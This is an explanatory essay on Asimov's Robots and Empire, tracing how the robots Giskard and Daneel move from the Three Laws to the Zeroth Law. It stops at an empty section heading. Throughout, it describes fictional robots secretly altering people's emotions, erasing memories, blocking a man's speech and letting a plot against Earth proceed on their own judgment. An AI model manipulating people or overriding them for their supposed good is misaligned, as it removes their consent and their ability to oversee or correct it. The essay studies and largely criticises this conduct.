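# How Giskard and Daneel Derive the Zeroth Law in Asimov's Robots and Empire

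## The novel, its two robots and the Three Laws

*Robots and Empire* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). Doubleday published it on 20 September 1985. It is the fourth of his robot novels, after *The Caves of Steel* (1954), *The Naked Sun* (1957) and *The Robots of Dawn* (1983). Its two central characters, R. Daneel Olivaw and R. Giskard Reventlov, are robots (the "R." stands for "robot"), and the rules in their brains require them to protect individual human beings. They reason their way to a further rule, the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the others and requires them to protect humanity as a whole. Giskard acts on this law and is destroyed as a result.

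Much of the novel is dialogue, and the most important conversations are between the two robots. Kirkus Reviews (1985) called the human drama "tame and talky" and Giskard and Daneel "the real heroes", and liked the book best where they struggle with the restrictions their own Laws impose. To follow that struggle, a reader needs to know what the Laws require and, more importantly, how they act on a robot.

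### The Three Laws

Asimov worked out his Laws of Robotics in 1940 with John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who published much of his early fiction, and each man afterwards gave the other most of the credit. All three Laws first appeared together in the short story "Runaround" (1942). Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article that treats the stories as a thought experiment in design, sets them out in order of rank:

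1. First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. Second Law: "A robot must obey orders given it by human beings", but not "where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. Third Law: "A robot must protect its own existence", provided that doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The exceptions written into the Second and Third Laws rank the three laws. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone, because the First Law overrides the Second. It must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because the Second Law overrides the Third, and on a literal reading it must even take itself apart if a human being tells it to.

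The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a robot has reason to act even without an order. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), officials obtain robots that lack this clause because ordinary ones keep "rescuing" workers from brief, fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation. Removing the clause also weakens the ban on injuring humans. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the Law, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it.

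The positronic brains of Asimov's fictional robots settle conflicts between the Laws through potentials, something like competing voltages, whose sizes depend on the situation. A lower Law can therefore override a higher one. This already happens in "Runaround", where a robot with an unusually strong Third Law receives a weak order to approach a source of danger. Close to the danger, self-preservation wins and the robot backs away. Farther out, the order wins and it comes forward again. It ends up walking in a circle at the distance where the two potentials are equal. Under a strict ranking, the robot would have gone straight in, since obedience outranks survival.

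Asimov's later novels take this much further. In one passage Clarke collects, the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second on worlds other than Earth, so a robot there would question an order to destroy itself and want a serious reason before obeying. According to another, harm "through an active deed outweighs, in general, harm through passivity", so the First Law's ban on injuring humans is generally stronger than its ban on letting them come to harm. A Law can also affect how quickly a robot responds, not only whether it acts. Clarke concludes that the Laws are "not absolutes" and that their force varies with a robot's programming, circumstances, earlier instructions and experience.

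A robot that weighs potentials can do a small harm to prevent a large one. In Asimov's first published robot story, a robot named Robbie snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, an injury that an absolute ban would forbid. When strong potentials oppose each other and the robot's brain cannot resolve the conflict, it goes into mental freeze-out, or "roblock" in the novels' slang, which can paralyse or ruin the brain.

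The stories have no agreed scale for weighing harms. A robot might have to choose, for example, between a high probability of a minor injury to one person and a low probability of a grave injury to another. Clarke observes that Asimov's treatments of this choice are somewhat inconsistent with one another and with the strict wording of the First Law. He attributes this to the Laws' purpose, which was to supply plots, and they did so because they were ambiguous. This makes Daneel and Giskard's reasoning harder to judge, because there is no official method to check it against.

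### Spacers, Settlers and Earth

The main action takes place in the year 4922. Long before, emigrants from Earth had settled fifty planets. Their descendants, the Spacers, live for several centuries, depend on robots for nearly everything and do not want to leave home. Earth has far more people than all the Spacer worlds together, but Spacers regard Earthpeople as barely human and for a long time forbade them to emigrate. The ban ended about two centuries before the story, and Earth has since sent out a second wave of colonists, the Settlers, who are short-lived, want nothing to do with robots and revere Earth almost as a holy place.

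By 4922 the Settlers are spreading and the Spacers are in decline. Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, a detailed plot summary on a fan-written site, describes the Spacer worlds as still somewhat stronger, but their people as much less willing to accept war casualties. A Spacer who wants to stop the Settlers therefore has a motive to look for another way, and Earth, which all the Settlers venerate, is the obvious target.

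Elijah Baley, a New York police detective and the hero of the three earlier novels, did more than anyone to let Earth's people leave the planet. His partner was Daneel, a "humaniform" robot, which means that he can't be told from a man by sight. The two became friends over several murder cases. Their last case took Baley to Aurora, the leading Spacer world, and its outcome opened the way for Earth to colonise again. Baley has been dead for 158 years when *Robots and Empire* begins. Daneel still thinks about what Baley said, especially in their last conversation, at Baley's deathbed, which Asimov tells in a flashback.

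Giskard can sense and alter human emotions, a power he has kept secret from everyone except Daneel. Because he has a metal exterior and looks like a machine, people who see the two together often mistake him for the lesser robot. Both belonged to Han Fastolfe, the Auroran roboticist who built Giskard and helped to build Daneel, and who was Baley's chief ally among the Spacers. Fastolfe has recently died and left them to Gladia Delmarre. She was born on the Spacer world of Solaria and moved to Aurora after Baley cleared her of a murder charge. She and Baley were lovers for a time.

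Three Aurorans oppose them. Kelden Amadiro, head of Aurora's Robotics Institute, lost to Baley two centuries earlier, still resents it, and wants Earth destroyed. Levular Mandamus, a much younger roboticist, brings him a way to do it. Mandamus is Gladia's fifth-generation descendant, and he checks that he is not also descended from Baley, since Amadiro would never trust a man who was. Vasilia Aliena, a roboticist and Fastolfe's estranged daughter, wants Giskard back. As a student she experimented on his programming and unknowingly gave him his mental powers.

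### The plot in outline

The novel has five parts, set on Aurora, Solaria, Baleyworld, Aurora again and Earth, with flashbacks throughout. It opens with the news that Solaria's human population has vanished, leaving millions of robots behind. Two Settler ships landed there to take some of the robots, and something destroyed both within hours. D. G. Baley, a Settler captain and seventh-generation descendant of Elijah's, asks Gladia to join him on a third attempt because the robots may listen to a native. Giskard gives her feelings a slight push and she agrees. On Solaria, the overseer of an estate, who turns out to be a humaniform robot, tries to kill D. G. The First Law does not stop her because her makers narrowed her definition of a human being to people who speak with a Solarian accent. Giskard disables her, and the party leaves with a compact nuclear intensifier that the Solarian robots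 had meant to use on the ship.

On Baleyworld, Gladia discovers that she can sway a crowd towards peace between Spacers and Settlers. The government of Aurora then calls her home. Vasilia has worked out what Giskard is, because she saw a Solarian working on a brain pattern that resembled her own old experiment. She confronts the two robots, claims Giskard and threatens to destroy Daneel. As they argue, Daneel states the Zeroth Law. Giskard cannot wholly accept it, but he accepts enough of it to stop Vasilia and erase her memory of his powers.

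Gladia and the robots then travel to Earth, where a gunman in the crowd at one of her speeches fires at Giskard. The attacker is another humaniform robot, who shuts down under questioning just as he utters a phrase containing the word "mile". With help from Sophia Quintana, an official in Earth's energy department, the robots connect the word with Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania site of a half-forgotten nuclear accident. There they find Amadiro and Mandamus with a set of nuclear intensifiers that will speed up the radioactive decay of the uranium and thorium in Earth's crust. The two men are quarrelling over the pace, because Amadiro wants to see the planet die in his own lifetime and Mandamus wants a process slow enough for people to leave. Giskard incapacitates Amadiro and wipes his memory. Mandamus then defends the slow version. According to *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire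 by Isaac Asimov* (Stoskopf, 2019), he says it will force Earth's people out to other worlds and end a reverence for Earth that holds the Settlers back from the farther reaches of space. Giskard lets him start the machines and erases his memory as well. He cannot be certain that he has chosen rightly, and the conflict wrecks his brain, but he passes his powers on to Daneel before it fails.

### Why Asimov wrote it

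In his memoir *I. Asimov* (1994), Asimov gave two reasons for writing *Robots and Empire*. He regarded Daneel as "the real hero of the series" and wanted to make him the protagonist at last. He also wanted to connect his robot fiction with his novels about a far-future Galactic Empire and the Foundation series, which follows that Empire's fall. He had built up these two bodies of work separately since the 1940s.

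Lester del Rey and Judy-Lynn del Rey, old friends of Asimov's and the editors of Del Rey Books, believed that readers would prefer the two universes to stay separate, and for a while they talked him out of connecting them. His editors at Doubleday told him to do what he really wanted.

The Empire has practically no robots in it, which Asimov had to explain. EBSCO's *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov* describes the 1983 novel as the first stage in accounting for their disappearance and *Robots and Empire* as the last. Asimov's solution was to send the robots into hiding and make them responsible for the Empire. SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac* describes the Empire as the result of a robot plot to secure humanity's survival among the stars, based on an argument that the First Law implies an overriding Zeroth Law. Asimov had come close to this idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where,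 according to SF Encyclopedia's *laws of robotics*, vast immobile machines do very slight harm to individuals for the greater good of humanity. Nobody in that story makes the practice a numbered Law.

Asimov also needed to explain why Earth is largely radioactive in *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), the first of the Empire novels. Readers assumed the cause was a nuclear war, but critics pointed out that a war heavy enough to leave such widespread radiation for centuries would have killed everything on the planet at the time. The nuclear intensifier gave Asimov a slower cause.

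Asimov had published the outcome decades before he wrote the reasoning that leads to it. Whatever Daneel and Giskard concluded in *Robots and Empire* (1985), Earth had to become radioactive, its people had to leave, the robots had to drop out of sight and an Empire had to follow. Giskard predicts that a dying Earth will send humanity out to fill the Galaxy, and the later history matches his prediction, but this is poor evidence that he reasoned well.

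## Giskard's power to read and adjust minds

Giskard's telepathy is the solution to the mystery in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983). The victim is Jander Panell, a humaniform robot of the same design as Daneel, whose mind has gone into permanent freeze-out. Fastolfe built Jander and lent him to Gladia. He says that only he has the skill to do this to a humaniform brain, but he denies doing it. He leads the Aurorans who want Earth's people to share in settling the Galaxy, so his enemies can use the affair to ruin both him and his policy. Baley comes from Earth to clear him.

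Baley catches out Amadiro, who wants Aurora to settle the Galaxy alone using humaniform robots but cannot build them without Fastolfe's know-how. Amadiro lets slip that Gladia thought of Jander as her husband. She had told no outsider this, so Amadiro must have heard it from Jander while secretly questioning him to learn how he worked. Amadiro has to compromise, and Earth gets its share of the Galaxy. In private, Baley works out that Giskard destroyed Jander, not the questioning. According to Fandom's summary of the novel, Baley had noticed that Giskard often acted as if he knew what other people were thinking. When Baley confronts him, Giskard admits it.

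Asimov leaves clues to Giskard's power. Baley, who has lived all his life in Earth's enclosed Cities, panics on the ship to Aurora, and Giskard comes to his rescue even though, as TV Tropes' *The Robots of Dawn* points out, Daneel was in the room and Giskard was outside it. Elsewhere Baley reflects idly that Giskard has never "intruded on him at an inconvenient moment" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Robots of Dawn Quotes*), which on a first reading sounds like praise for a well-trained servant.

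### An accident of programming

Fastolfe raised his daughter Vasilia himself, against Auroran custom. Giskard was her nurse and companion, so he was at hand when she began to experiment as a student, and her experiments accidentally made him telepathic.

Asimov had written about a telepathic robot before, in "Liar!" (1941), and Fastolfe mentions the case in *The Robots of Dawn*. That robot, Herbie, also got his telepathy by accident. He can read minds but can't change them, and he counts hurt feelings as harm under the First Law, so he tells people whatever they want to hear, but the lies hurt them too. Finally he faces a question that will hurt someone whether he answers it or stays silent, and the contradiction destroys his brain.

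The later novels keep the principle that hurt feelings count as harm. Clarke quotes a passage in which repelling a friendly gesture "would do injury" in the First Law's sense. Herbie could see distress coming but had only words to prevent it, whereas Giskard can enter the mind and reduce the distress itself. Giskard could therefore often still act in a dilemma like the one that ruined Herbie.

Nobody designed this ability, and no roboticist decided how the First Law should apply to it. Giskard has to settle questions himself, such as whether a small change to someone's feelings is an injury and whether it matters if the person would have agreed to it. He can't ask a human expert without revealing his secret.

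### What he perceives and what he can change

Giskard perceives emotions and can tell roughly what a person wants or intends, but he does not seem able to read a plan directly from someone's mind. The plot of *Robots and Empire* depends on this limit. Giskard is in the house when Mandamus visits Gladia near the beginning, but the robots spend most of the book trying to discover what Mandamus and Amadiro are going to do. They finally locate the scheme from a single word, "mile".

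In the earlier novel, however, Giskard shut Jander down with highly technical knowledge he took from Fastolfe's mind, according to Fandom's summary. Perhaps he could read Fastolfe in more detail because he had been Fastolfe's companion all his life, whereas he had hardly met Mandamus. The technical knowledge would also explain how he could shut Jander down at all. In another passage that Clarke quotes, a robot facing two equally harmful options picks one at random and "does not go into mental freeze-out". If robots of this period can do that, a crude contradiction like the one that disabled Herbie would not have worked on Jander.

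Giskard can strengthen or weaken a person's feelings, prevent a particular action and remove memories. He can also rewrite a robot's programming or stop its brain altogether, as he does to the overseer on Solaria after she overpowers Daneel. He has more freedom with robots because the First Law protects only human beings. He has to consider whether adjusting a person's mind is itself an injury, whereas with a robot he considers who owns it, what orders he is under and whether any human will suffer from its loss.

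### How he judges that an adjustment is harmless

Clarke notes that "the psychological dangers of mind manipulation" limit Giskard's powers. Any adjustment might damage the person, and Giskard must estimate the damage beforehand. Most of his known adjustments to people strengthen a tendency that is already there. According to TV Tropes, he subtly influenced Gladia, Fastolfe and the Chairman of Aurora's legislature so that Baley could work on the Jander case. None of the three needed much changing, because Gladia already trusted Baley, Fastolfe was desperate for help, and the Chairman's real work was to mediate political disputes, which gave him reason to want this one settled. Two centuries later, Giskard gives Gladia's feelings the slight push that sends her to Solaria.

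The First Law gives Giskard a good reason to strengthen existing wishes rather than plant new ones. Doing so alters the mind less, and the person goes on to do something they might have done anyway. This rule still requires judgment, because most people have many tendencies, some of them contradictory, and choosing which to strengthen gives him a great deal of control over what they do. The rule also doesn't cover blocking a disclosure or erasing a memory, and Giskard does both.

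Uncertainty is also unpleasant for a robot. In a passage in Goodreads' *Robots and Empire Quotes*, a robot explains that the Laws normally push him so firmly that he knows at once what to do. When the push is weaker, he is less certain and comes closer to "ill being". Even when a decision takes him a millisecond instead of a nanosecond, he would not want the sensation to last longer. An ordinary household robot rarely feels this uncertainty, because most of the harms it deals with are obvious. Giskard, however, has been judging harm to minds, which is seldom obvious, since Vasilia was a girl.

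### Jander, Baley and the emigration from Earth

In *The Robots of Dawn*, nobody has thought of a Zeroth Law yet, so Giskard has to justify all his actions by the First Law alone.

Shutting down Jander is the hardest to justify. The First Law doesn't protect Jander, because he is a robot, but Gladia regarded him as her husband, and Giskard could tell better than anyone how much she would grieve. Fastolfe would suffer as well, since he would be the only suspect. Giskard had to weigh these harms against what would follow if Amadiro got the secret of humaniform robots. Aurora would take the Galaxy, and Earth's people would stay shut up in their Cities. Amadiro's robots would also be a danger themselves. To prepare a planet perfectly for human beings, they would have to live as human beings do, even ageing and having children, and Baley asks how long it would be before they decided that they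 were the real humans.

So the First Law argument requires Giskard to weigh certain harm to two people he knew well against probable harm to an enormous number of people he had never met, many of them not yet born. The argument works only if he may add up those remote harms, and the First Law as written has no provision for adding. Asimov's robots do sometimes decide by the number of people affected. "So we go by numbers", a character explains in one of the stories Clarke cites, because judging people by talent or usefulness would take a robot too long. Giskard also had to overcome the general principle that active harm weighs more than passive harm, since he hurt Gladia himself but would only have allowed the confinement of Earth's people.

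Summaries of the novel disagree about why Giskard shut down Jander. According to EBSCO's entry, he acted to protect Jander's creator, Fastolfe. This makes sense if it means protecting Fastolfe's secrets, because the shutdown made his public position much worse. Fandom gives two motives, to stop Amadiro and to bring Baley to Aurora. The second is difficult to defend under the First Law. Giskard wanted to examine Baley to find out whether Fastolfe was right about Earth's people, but he could have looked for a way to do so that didn't take Jander from Gladia.

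Baley passed the test, and Giskard concluded that Earth's people should be the ones to settle the Galaxy because, in TV Tropes' paraphrase, they "can see the walls of their prison". The Spacers live in comfort and don't see any walls. Once Baley had guessed the secret, Giskard let him keep the knowledge but put a block in his mind that stopped him from revealing it, even by accident. The block was the smaller of the two adjustments, and Baley lost little by it, since he wanted Earth's people to leave the planet as much as Giskard did. But it still restricted what a sane adult could say, and Giskard imposed it for reasons that went well beyond Baley's own good.

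Giskard then worked for emigration directly. According to Fandom's article on him, he travelled to Earth with Fastolfe and reprogrammed some of the robots there to influence Earth's officials in favour of colonisation. This is perhaps his easiest intervention to defend under the First Law, because each official received at most a mild influence and the likely benefit to people who had never been able to leave was large. But it was also the first to affect people he would never meet, through robots he could not supervise, so he could not check that each effect was as harmless as he had supposed. The Spacers also stood to lose. One of them predicts in *The Robots of Dawn* that his people, surrounded by a livelier civilisation, would "wither away by the mere force of the comparison".

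### Why secrecy leads to more adjustment

Most people would be horrified to learn that a household robot could read and alter their minds. Under the First Law, that horror is harm, and the inaction clause requires Giskard to prevent it if he can. If someone finds out, he can make them forget. Erasing one recent memory, if he is careful, seems to do less damage than a lifetime of fear. Clarke gives much the same reasoning, and Fandom also lists preventing discovery among the ways Giskard used his power in accordance with the Laws. Apart from Baley, the only human who deduces the extent of his powers is Vasilia, whose memory he later erases.

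The argument is odd because the harm Giskard protects people from is the distress of knowing about him. If he stopped adjusting minds and said so, they would have less to fear. He could reply that stopping would allow every harm his power might have prevented, which is a serious reply under the inaction clause. But it also means that the more good he thinks he can do, the stronger his reason to stay hidden.

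Giskard's helpfulness also makes discovery more likely. Baley guessed that Giskard could read and adjust minds because the robot kept arriving when he was needed. Every time Giskard helps, he leaves more evidence of his power, and anyone who pieces it together gives him a reason to make another adjustment.

Giskard's secrecy also weakens the protection people get from the Second Law. A person who knew about his power could order him to leave their mind alone. The First Law might override that order in an emergency, but in ordinary cases he would have to weigh it. People who don't know about the power can't give the order, so they lose this protection without Giskard ever having to disobey them.

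### Clarke's charge of paternalism

In the second part of his article, published in January 1994, Clarke argues that the original Three Laws already gave robots considerable autonomy, but that adding the Zeroth Law makes them more likely to take a superior, parental attitude towards people. They secretly manage people for people's own good. He observes that the humans in *Robots and Empire* "seem more like their playthings", and he is not surprised that the robots conclude that choosing among human beings isn't enough and that "we must be able to shape". He adds that in the later novels, humanity becomes placid and stagnates as a result, because it has no challenges left.

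The charge is a good one, though the problem began earlier than Clarke says. He uses the Zeroth and First Laws together to explain why a robot would erase memories, but the First Law is enough, because the robot is protecting an individual from distress. Giskard had already shut down Jander, steered Aurora's politics and blocked Baley's speech when only the Three Laws existed. Clarke quotes an earlier joke that fits Giskard exactly, in which Baley says that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is "for the human being's ultimate good after all".

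In *The Robots of Dawn*, Baley leads a movement of people on Earth who are teaching themselves to live outside the Cities. When he goes outdoors on Aurora he is frightened, and the robots, especially Giskard, keep trying to step in, though Baley would rather get used to it. His discomfort is part of learning what Giskard wants Earth's people to learn, but a robot governed by the First Law naturally tries to relieve it.

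The novels' best defense of Giskard is that he uses his power to make people less dependent on robots. Asimov uses Spacer society to show what happens when machines look after people too well, and Giskard sides against it. He helps Earth's people leave for worlds where they will manage without robots, which an ordinary paternalist would be unlikely to choose. He also keeps most of his adjustments small, lets Baley remember, and does not claim to understand human beings well. He says, "I remain ignorant except where circumstance helps me", as quoted in the Goodreads collection for *Robots and Empire*.

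This answers Clarke's charge about pampering but does much less to answer his charge about control. The Settlers are free of robots as far as they know, but a robot helped decide that they should become Settlers, and none of them had a chance to object. Giskard's modesty doesn't help them either, because nobody else is in a position to tell him if he has misjudged something.

Asimov's fiction makes this kind of arrangement easy to accept. *Managing and Manipulating History*, Käkelä's study of Asimov and Robert Heinlein, finds that their future histories maintain a constant sense of impending crisis, which justifies far-sighted characters in steering society. The solutions are temporary, and everyone outside the elite gets a predetermined future. Käkelä is describing a pattern across both writers' work, but Giskard fits it well. In both novels he acts as a political crisis approaches, and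 he never has a calm period in which he could ask permission.

### How the power enlarges the First Law

Clarke reports a rule from one of the early stories that the First Law does not operate when a robot knows it is powerless to prevent a harm. If a household robot on Aurora hears that politicians are planning something that will ruin millions of lives, it can't stop them, so the inaction clause does not apply. But Giskard can sense hostility in a politician and weaken it, so if he does nothing, he allows the harms that the politician's policy causes.

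Giskard's reach grows further on Baleyworld, where he faces thousands of people at once for the first time. He notices that there are far fewer emotions than reasons, so a crowd, which responds mainly to emotion, is easier to predict than a single person. Crowds and governments decide what happens to whole planets. The First Law protects "a human being", so a robot applying it to a war or a migration would have to work out the effects on each person separately, including people it cannot identify.

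Giskard can change the course of history by adjusting minds, but he has no theory for reliably predicting where a change will lead. Fastolfe speculated about Laws of Humanics, rules of human behaviour that would be a counterpart to the Laws of Robotics, and dreamed of a mathematical science, psychohistory, that would use them to predict the broad course of the future. He told Baley that with such a science people would know what to do to make things better "instead of merely speculating", but he doubted that anyone would ever found it. Even without it, Giskard cannot simply decline to use his power, because of the inaction clause. In a line from *Robots and Empire* that Clarke quotes, one of the two robots says that he senses "the oncoming of catastrophe" and can only follow the Laws.

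## How Daneel reaches the Zeroth Law, step by step

Daneel needs most of the novel to reach the Zeroth Law, and he works out much of it in private conversations with Giskard. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, contrasts the Three Laws, which humans established, with the Zeroth Law, which comes out of a dialogue between robots. Daneel and Giskard have talked to each other for so many decades that they hardly need whole sentences. In one exchange in the Goodreads collection, Daneel whispers "Clouds. Unseen", and Asimov explains that the sky has clouded over, so Gladia could not have seen Solaria even if she had waited.

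The robots have to put the new law into words, accept it as binding, and be able to act on it when the First Law conflicts with it. Daneel and Giskard do these things at different times and in different orders.

### A threat the Laws do not reach

The robots' suspicions begin when Mandamus visits Gladia to ask whether he is descended from Baley. She gives him some evidence that he isn't. He says it won't satisfy Amadiro, yet he seems triumphant. According to Fandom's summary, Daneel and Giskard later work out that he was triumphant because the evidence had satisfied him. He hoped to win Amadiro's favour by striking at Earth, and he could not have done that as a close relative of an Earthman.

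The robots infer from clues like this that a catastrophe is coming, but they don't know what it will be, when it will happen or how to prevent it. This leaves them with very little to do under the First Law, because a robot can't apply the inaction clause without knowing roughly who is in danger and what would help. The only people Daneel and Giskard can identify are the suspects, Amadiro and Mandamus, whom the First Law protects as firmly as anyone on Earth. So the robots have a definite reason not to hurt the two Aurorans but only a vague reason to stop them.

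Clarke makes the more general point that, under a strict reading of the First Law, a robot would protect one person even if the survival of humanity were at risk, for example from a deadly virus or from an alien or mutant race. Other robots in Asimov's fiction are less strict. A character in one of the stories Clarke quotes asks whether a robot might harm one person to save two others, or three, "or even three billion others", and suggests that the robot may have put saving a whole Federation ahead of a single life. Daneel and Giskard could perhaps have argued the same way about the people of Earth if they had known what Amadiro meant to do. At this point they have only a foreboding, which weighs little against certain injury to a particular man.

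### The Solarian definition of a human being

On Solaria, Daneel and Giskard learn that the First Law can fail to protect people even when a robot's brain is working properly. Gladia grew up there, but none of the robots the party questions knows her or can say where their masters went. When D. G. turns to the overseer of an estate, a humaniform robot like Daneel named Landaree, she attacks him at once. She refuses to recognise D. G. or Daneel as human. She does recognise Gladia, but not strongly enough to set aside her instructions to destroy intruders. Daneel holds her off briefly before she overpowers him, and then Giskard shuts her down.

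Afterwards the party cannot understand how a robot could have attacked a man. Landaree recognised only Gladia, who has a Solarian accent, so Daneel infers that the overseer counted only people with that accent as human. This disturbs D. G., who sees that the Solarians would be in danger too, because their own robots might attack any of them whose accent slipped for a moment. The party concludes that the Solarians really have abandoned the planet. To keep Giskard's secret, Daneel says that Landaree stopped because her instructions conflicted with Gladia's orders. Gladia is sceptical, but nobody has a better explanation.

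The Solarians changed what the First Law covered by changing the meaning of "human being", so they did not need to change the Law's wording. Landaree's version could still forbid her to injure a human being, and by her own definition she wasn't trying to injure one. Clarke regards the robots' discovery of this as the turning point, because it shows them that roboticists can modify the Laws indirectly, through the definitions they build in. He quotes a passage in which the Laws might turn out to be "whatever those who design robots define them to be".

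The robots respond first by settling on their own definition of a human being. They reason that if different robots use different narrow definitions, the result can only be "measureless destruction", so they decide to count every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human. Making this decision is unusual for a robot, even though it looks like common sense. Landaree used the definition her makers gave her, whereas Daneel and Giskard choose theirs by asking what would happen if robots adopted one definition or another. Inaba describes Asimov's later robots in general as beginning to ask for themselves what protecting human beings means, starting with who counts as human.

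Daneel then says that if the Laws are not absolute and human beings can modify them, perhaps, under proper conditions, "we ourselves might mod—". He can't finish the word. Giskard faintly tells him to go no further, and Daneel agrees, a slight hum obscuring his voice.

Daneel stops because his brain prevents him from continuing, though Giskard offers no argument against the idea. The hum suggests that Daneel is close to mental freeze-out. Asimov's robots had this kind of protection from the beginning. Clarke quotes the first robot story's claim that a robot would become completely inoperable long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law.

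A robot also has reason to find the thought of changing the Laws unpleasant. In a speech in the Goodreads collection, a robot imagines being "utterly without Laws, as humans are", with no clear decision about how to respond to anything, and calls it unbearable. A robot who can change the Laws still has Laws, but he has to decide what they ought to be without a Law to guide him.

A few pages later the robots try again. "Then First Law is not enough and we must—" one of them begins, and both fall into a helpless silence. Daneel had asked whether robots might be able to change the Laws. Now they go further and think that the First Law is inadequate and that they have to do something about it. They can't yet say where this reasoning is going, and neither has stated the new law, let alone accepted it.

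### Baley's tapestry

Daneel still needs an idea of what the First Law leaves out, and he finds it in something Baley told him 158 years earlier. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* reports that Daneel traces the Zeroth Law to his memory of Baley's dying words.

Baley tells Daneel that his own death is not important, and that no individual human death is. He says that people leave their work behind, and that each person's work becomes part of a totality that lasts as long as humanity does. He compares all human lives, past, present and future, to a tapestry that has been growing for tens of thousands of years and has become more elaborate and, on the whole, more beautiful. An individual life is one thread in it. Baley asks whether Daneel understands, and Daneel says he does.

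Baley seems to be trying to make his death easier for Daneel, who is watching a friend die. He ends by telling Daneel to keep his mind on the tapestry and "not let the trailing off of a single thread affect you". Because Baley is human, a robot would normally treat this instruction as binding under the Second Law. The First Law outranks the Second, so the instruction could not have made Daneel stand by while someone he could save was dying. But it could guide how he thought about a death he couldn't prevent, and he has remembered it ever since. Baley gave the instruction to Daneel and not to Giskard, which may partly explain why Daneel can state a law about humanity as a whole, while Giskard, who knows far more about what goes on in people's minds, has trouble accepting it.

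The tapestry gives Daneel something for a new law to protect. Clarke points out that Baley's image treats humanity both as a set of individuals who each contribute something and as a thing in its own right, like "the State". Baley includes people who have not been born. He also includes the Spacers, whom he calls an offshoot that adds to the tapestry's beauty, even though he had spent years fighting Spacer policy. If he had left them out, Daneel might have learned to protect only Earth and the Settlers, another narrow definition like Landaree's.

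Baley is talking about his own death and how Daneel should feel when a person dies. He does not say that a robot may injure or kill one person for the sake of humanity. Daneel turns Baley's remark about what matters into a rule about what robots must do. Whether the First Law entitles him to do this is a separate question.

Meanwhile, Giskard has also begun to think about very large numbers of people. After Gladia's speech on Baleyworld, Daneel assumes that Giskard swayed both her and the crowd, and is surprised to learn that it took very little manipulation. Giskard concludes that laws for predicting history must deal with large populations, "the larger the better", and suggests that this might be the First Law of Psychohistory. His discovery is about how humanity behaves, while Daneel has been thinking about what humanity is worth. It would be extremely useful to a robot who already had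 a duty to humanity, but it does not show that robots have such a duty.

### The confrontation with Vasilia

Vasilia finds out about Giskard partly by guesswork. She has been touring the Spacer worlds to gather data on their scientific achievements, and although she spent longest on Solaria, the Solarians shared nothing with her. She speculated to Amadiro that they had built a semi-portable nuclear intensifier, were making humaniform robots, were working on telepathic robots, and intended to leave their planet. Her guess about telepathy later leads her to Giskard, through the brain pattern she had seen a Solarian working on. Amadiro doubts her until news arrives, as she predicted, that an Auroran ship has been destroyed on Solaria while the Settler ship carrying Giskard escaped.

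When Aurora's officials interview Gladia, Giskard reads Amadiro's emotions and works out that his plans seem to involve nuclear intensifiers and humaniform robots. The robots now have a definite suspicion, but they still don't know how the plan will work.

Vasilia then comes to take Giskard. During the argument, she also decides that Daneel should be dismantled "without delay" because his case is too dangerous to wait for the law, and says she will deal with any legal repercussions afterwards.

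The Three Laws give the robots little help against Vasilia. She is a human being, so the First Law protects her and the Second Law gives weight to her orders. Gladia owns both robots and her wishes count too, but on a literal reading the Second Law doesn't distinguish between an owner and anyone else. Dismantling Daneel would not directly injure a human being. If Vasilia takes Giskard, Amadiro can probably carry out his plan against Earth, but the robots have only inferred the plan's existence and don't know whom it will hurt or how.

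Daneel answers her with a general principle: "Humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being." He immediately adds that there is a law greater than the First Law, and states it.

After Solaria, Daneel had broken off in the middle of a word. Now he finishes, probably in part because the danger has become clearer and more urgent. His wording may also help, since a robot may find it easier to recognise a law than to make one. Earlier he had asked whether robots might modify the Laws, and his brain resists modifying them. He now tells Vasilia that there *is* a greater law, as though it had always existed and he had only just noticed it.

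### The four Laws

Clarke sets out the complete revised set, in order of rank:

- Zeroth Law: "A robot may not injure humanity", and it may not, "through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".
- First Law: the old wording stands, followed by a new exception, "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics".
- Second Law: robots must still obey human beings, but not when an order conflicts with "the Zeroth or First Law".
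- Third Law: robots must still protect themselves, but not when doing so conflicts with any of the three laws above.

The new law is numbered zero because lower-numbered laws rank higher in the original set, and this one outranks the First. Calling it the First Law and renumbering the others would have been confusing, since everyone already knew them by their old numbers.

SF Encyclopedia and Inaba print "harm humanity" and "by inaction" where Clarke has "injure humanity" and "through inaction". The meaning is the same, but Clarke's version follows the First Law more closely. Daneel's law replaces "a human being" in the First Law with "humanity" and keeps the inaction clause. A robot must therefore avoid damaging humanity and also prevent damage by others, even if nobody has asked it to.

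The most important amendment is the new exception in the First Law, which previously had none. The Second and Third Laws already gave way to higher laws, so the Zeroth Law only adds one more exception to each. Under the amended First Law, a robot may injure a person, or leave them in danger, if protecting them would harm humanity.

Human morality already has exceptions of this kind. EPFL's *Three Laws of Robotics* recounts that in "Evidence" (1946), Asimov's robot psychologist Susan Calvin compares the First Law to the ordinary expectation that people will not harm each other, which allows for extreme cases such as war or saving a greater number. Her comparison leaves out that a person who harms someone in an emergency can usually name the people they were trying to save. Daneel's exception applies to humanity, so a robot might invoke it without being able to name anyone.

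Calvin also comes very close to stating the Zeroth Law in "The Evitable Conflict", published 35 years before Robots and Empire. In a passage that Shmoop quotes, she says that the Machines work for all humanity, and that in their version of the First Law "No Machine may harm humanity" or let it come to harm by doing nothing. Daneel's law forbids the same two things, and the main difference is how each rule relates to the First Law. Calvin is explaining what the First Law amounts to for machines that manage the world's economy, while Daneel keeps the First Law and places a separate law above it, so the two can conflict. Calvin is also a human expert describing machines from outside, whereas Daneel is proposing a law for himself and Giskard to follow.

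### Why Giskard erases Vasilia's memory

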